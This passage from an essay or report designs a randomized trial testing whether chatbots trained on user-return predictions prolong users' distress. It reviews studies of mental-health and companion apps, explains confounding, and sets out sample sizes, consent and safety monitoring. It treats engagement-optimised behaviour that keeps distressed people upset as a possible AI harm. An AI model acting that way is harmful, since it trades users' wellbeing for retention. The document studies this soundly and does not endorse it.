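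The associations are small. Initial use one standard deviation above average predicts well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower through this path. Initial use did not directly predict later well-being (p = 0.51). The important link is therefore between heavy use, little company and low well-being, all recorded in the second survey. Chatbot use could reduce time with friends, or people who have lost friends could turn to chatbots.

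Studies of Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, Ash, suggest the opposite. In *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) sorted users by how they used the app. Among the 298 who answered questionnaires at the start and three weeks later, depression fell by about half a standard deviation. In a larger group whose depression scores were predicted by a model, the heaviest users improved by 0.54 standard deviations and early dropouts by 0.13.

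Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users of Ash for four weeks. Those who opened it on more days ended with better sleep, relationships and life satisfaction, after adjustment for their starting levels. Using it on ten more days was associated with about 0.27 more points of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The number of messages users sent made no detectable difference. These results count against treating all engagement as suspect, and they fit the idea that regular visits can be a good sign, though long conversations need not be.

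However, neither Ash study had a control group, and company employees helped write both. People tend to download a mental-health app when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Van Swearingen and colleagues also included only people who answered the four-week survey. These participants used Ash on a median of 19 days out of 28, whereas more than half of users in the larger study dropped out early.

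Both sets of findings could be right, because the products, the users and the length of follow-up all differ. Both could also arise if the chatbots had no effect. Suppose a companion app has no effect on well-being, and 1,000 of its long-standing users all rate their well-being at 6 out of 10. During the year, 300 of them lose a partner or a job, and their ratings fall to 4. By the end, 60% of these 300 are heavy users, compared with 30% of the rest. Heavy users then average 5.1 and light users 5.6.

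Suppose 1,000 people start using a mental-health app when their distress is at 8 out of 10. Within a month, distress falls to 4 for 600 of them and stays at 8 for the other 400, and both groups would have had the same results without the app. Feeling better makes it easier to keep up a routine, so 70% of those who improve use the app regularly, compared with 50% of the others. Regular users' distress therefore falls by an average of 2.7 points and other users' by 1.9, which could be mistaken for evidence that the app reduces distress.

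Adjusting for starting scores doesn't remove the bias in either example, because everyone starts at the same level and the bias comes from what happens in their lives afterwards. More frequent surveys would show whether use tends to change before or after mood does, but only random assignment would ensure that events such as job losses were spread evenly between the groups.

### A trial of the retention signal

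A decisive trial would give each real user one of the twin chatbots described earlier, one trained on real predictions of whether users will return and the other on shuffled predictions. The company should first run a small trial to check that the chatbot trained on real predictions brings people back more often.

The company should keep each person on the same version throughout, because a conversation on Monday can affect how she feels on Tuesday. It could ask people to join while they are calm, then randomly assign each participant to one of the two versions when she first writes a message that a classifier labels as distressed, before the chatbot replies. Everyone would then be upset at the start, as far as the classifier can tell, and neither version could have influenced who entered the trial.

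If a woman tells the chatbot she is upset that her sister has gone quiet, the company should ask her outside the chat to find out when she feels better. It could text her an hour later, at bedtime and the next morning to ask whether she is still upset about it. These texts would also reach users who had not opened the app again. Her answer at bedtime matters more than anything she typed during the chat.

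The questions may remind people of their troubles. Since both groups get them, this shouldn't favour either version, but it could lengthen everyone's distress a little. The company could measure this effect by skipping the earlier messages for a random part of each group and asking those people only the next morning.

Some effects take longer than one evening to appear. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, interest in future AI companionship changed after a month of conversations but not after a single session. The company could therefore keep people on their assigned version for eight weeks and send them a short mood question on fixed days. The main long-term outcome should be these answers rather than the number of later distressed conversations.

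Researchers also need to choose in advance which groups they will examine separately, and to record the relevant traits before assignment. Likely candidates are people with symptoms of depression, people with nobody else to talk to, and people who used the chatbot heavily before the trial. If researchers tested twenty groups chosen afterwards, each at the usual 5% significance level, they would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one effect that wasn't there, assuming the tests were independent.

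### How many people the trial needs

The necessary size depends on how rare and how large the effect is. Let *p* be the share of people still upset the next morning with the twin trained on shuffled predictions, and δ the rise caused by the return signal. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level, δ must be about 2.8 times this standard error, which gives

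n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ² per group.

Suppose *p*, the share of people still upset the next morning, is 16.4%. This is the share of exchanges in which users expressed general distress with the existing version of Ash in Slingshot AI's live test. Detecting a rise of one percentage point then requires 16 × 0.164 × 0.836/0.01², or about 22,000 people per group. The real value of *p* may be quite different, and at 50% the same calculation gives 40,000 per group.

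An effect on a small minority is much harder to detect. If the signal raises the share of users still upset by 20 percentage points, but only among the 2% most susceptible to it, the average rise is 0.4 points, and the trial needs about 137,000 people per group. A trial that large is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users but not for a university.

Recruiting the people most likely to be affected is far more efficient. Suppose that 40% of susceptible people would still be upset the next morning without the signal:

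| Who takes part | Average rise | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All users, each equally affected | 1 point | 22,000 |
| All users, of whom 2% are affected | 0.4 points | 137,000 |
| A screened group, of whom 20% are affected | 4 points | 2,400 |
| Only people who are affected | 20 points | 96 |

For simplicity, the third row assumes that everyone in the screened group has the same 40% rate. Nobody knows how to recruit only the people in the last row, but even a crude questionnaire that raised their share from 2% to 20% would reduce the trial to a size that outside researchers could afford. But they could screen for the wrong trait. For example, a trial of people with depression would miss an effect that occurred mainly in recently bereaved people.

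If only 60% of people answer the follow-up message, a group that needs 22,000 answers must start with about 37,000 people, and people in the two groups must still be similarly willing to answer. Testing five chosen subgroups requires about 50% more people in each subgroup, because each test uses a stricter 1% significance level to allow for the number of tests.

Adding users can't compensate for having too few training runs, as the earlier example of five pairs of twins showed. If the true effects of different runs have a standard deviation of one percentage point, detecting an average effect of 0.4 points would take about 50 pairs even with unlimited users, because 2.8 × 1/√50 is about 0.4. A single pair can show only whether one model keeps its users upset for longer than its twin.

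### Testing on people who are upset

Doctors regularly run trials with distressed people, including trials of chatbots. In one, according to ReachMD, researchers randomly assigned 995 students with psychological distress to a conversational AI, group therapy or a waiting list. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* describes a trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, in which researchers prompted people to use the chatbot every day for 30 days and assessed them after four and eight weeks. Those researchers were offering something they hoped would help, whereas researchers testing the retention signal would be looking for harm. Such a trial is therefore easiest to justify when the signal is already part of the product.

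Even removing the signal could hurt some people. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports research in which some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed, and some ChatGPT users said they felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. In a trial where one group keeps the familiar model and the other gets a replacement, the second group may therefore be more upset only because the model changed. Giving both groups a newly trained twin would make the comparison fairer, but it would expose more people to a change. Recruiting new users, who have no favourite version to lose, would avoid both problems.

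Participants should give explicit consent, beyond accepting the app's terms of service. The researchers could explain that the versions differ in training, that one of them might affect how long bad moods last, and that participants won't know which they have. Naming the suspected effect might make some people watch their moods more closely, but it should do so equally in both groups. People who agree may also be less vulnerable than those who refuse, so the results should be applied to everyone else with caution.

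Kirk and colleagues offer a model for protecting participants. Two ethics bodies reviewed their study, every conversation had a button for reporting harm, and participants received information about human–AI relationships at the end. A trial with distressed people would need more safeguards. Anyone who mentions suicide should immediately get the safest available response and a route to human help, whichever version of the chatbot they are using. Researchers should keep following these participants and count them in their original group, because leaving them out could hide the worst effects.

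An independent board should check each group's results during the trial and have the power to stop it. Checking five times at the ordinary 5% level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, so the board needs a stricter threshold for each check, fixed before the trial starts. It could reasonably accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for declaring a version safe, because a false alarm would lose the company some time and data, while missing a real harm could leave thousands of people upset for longer than necessary.
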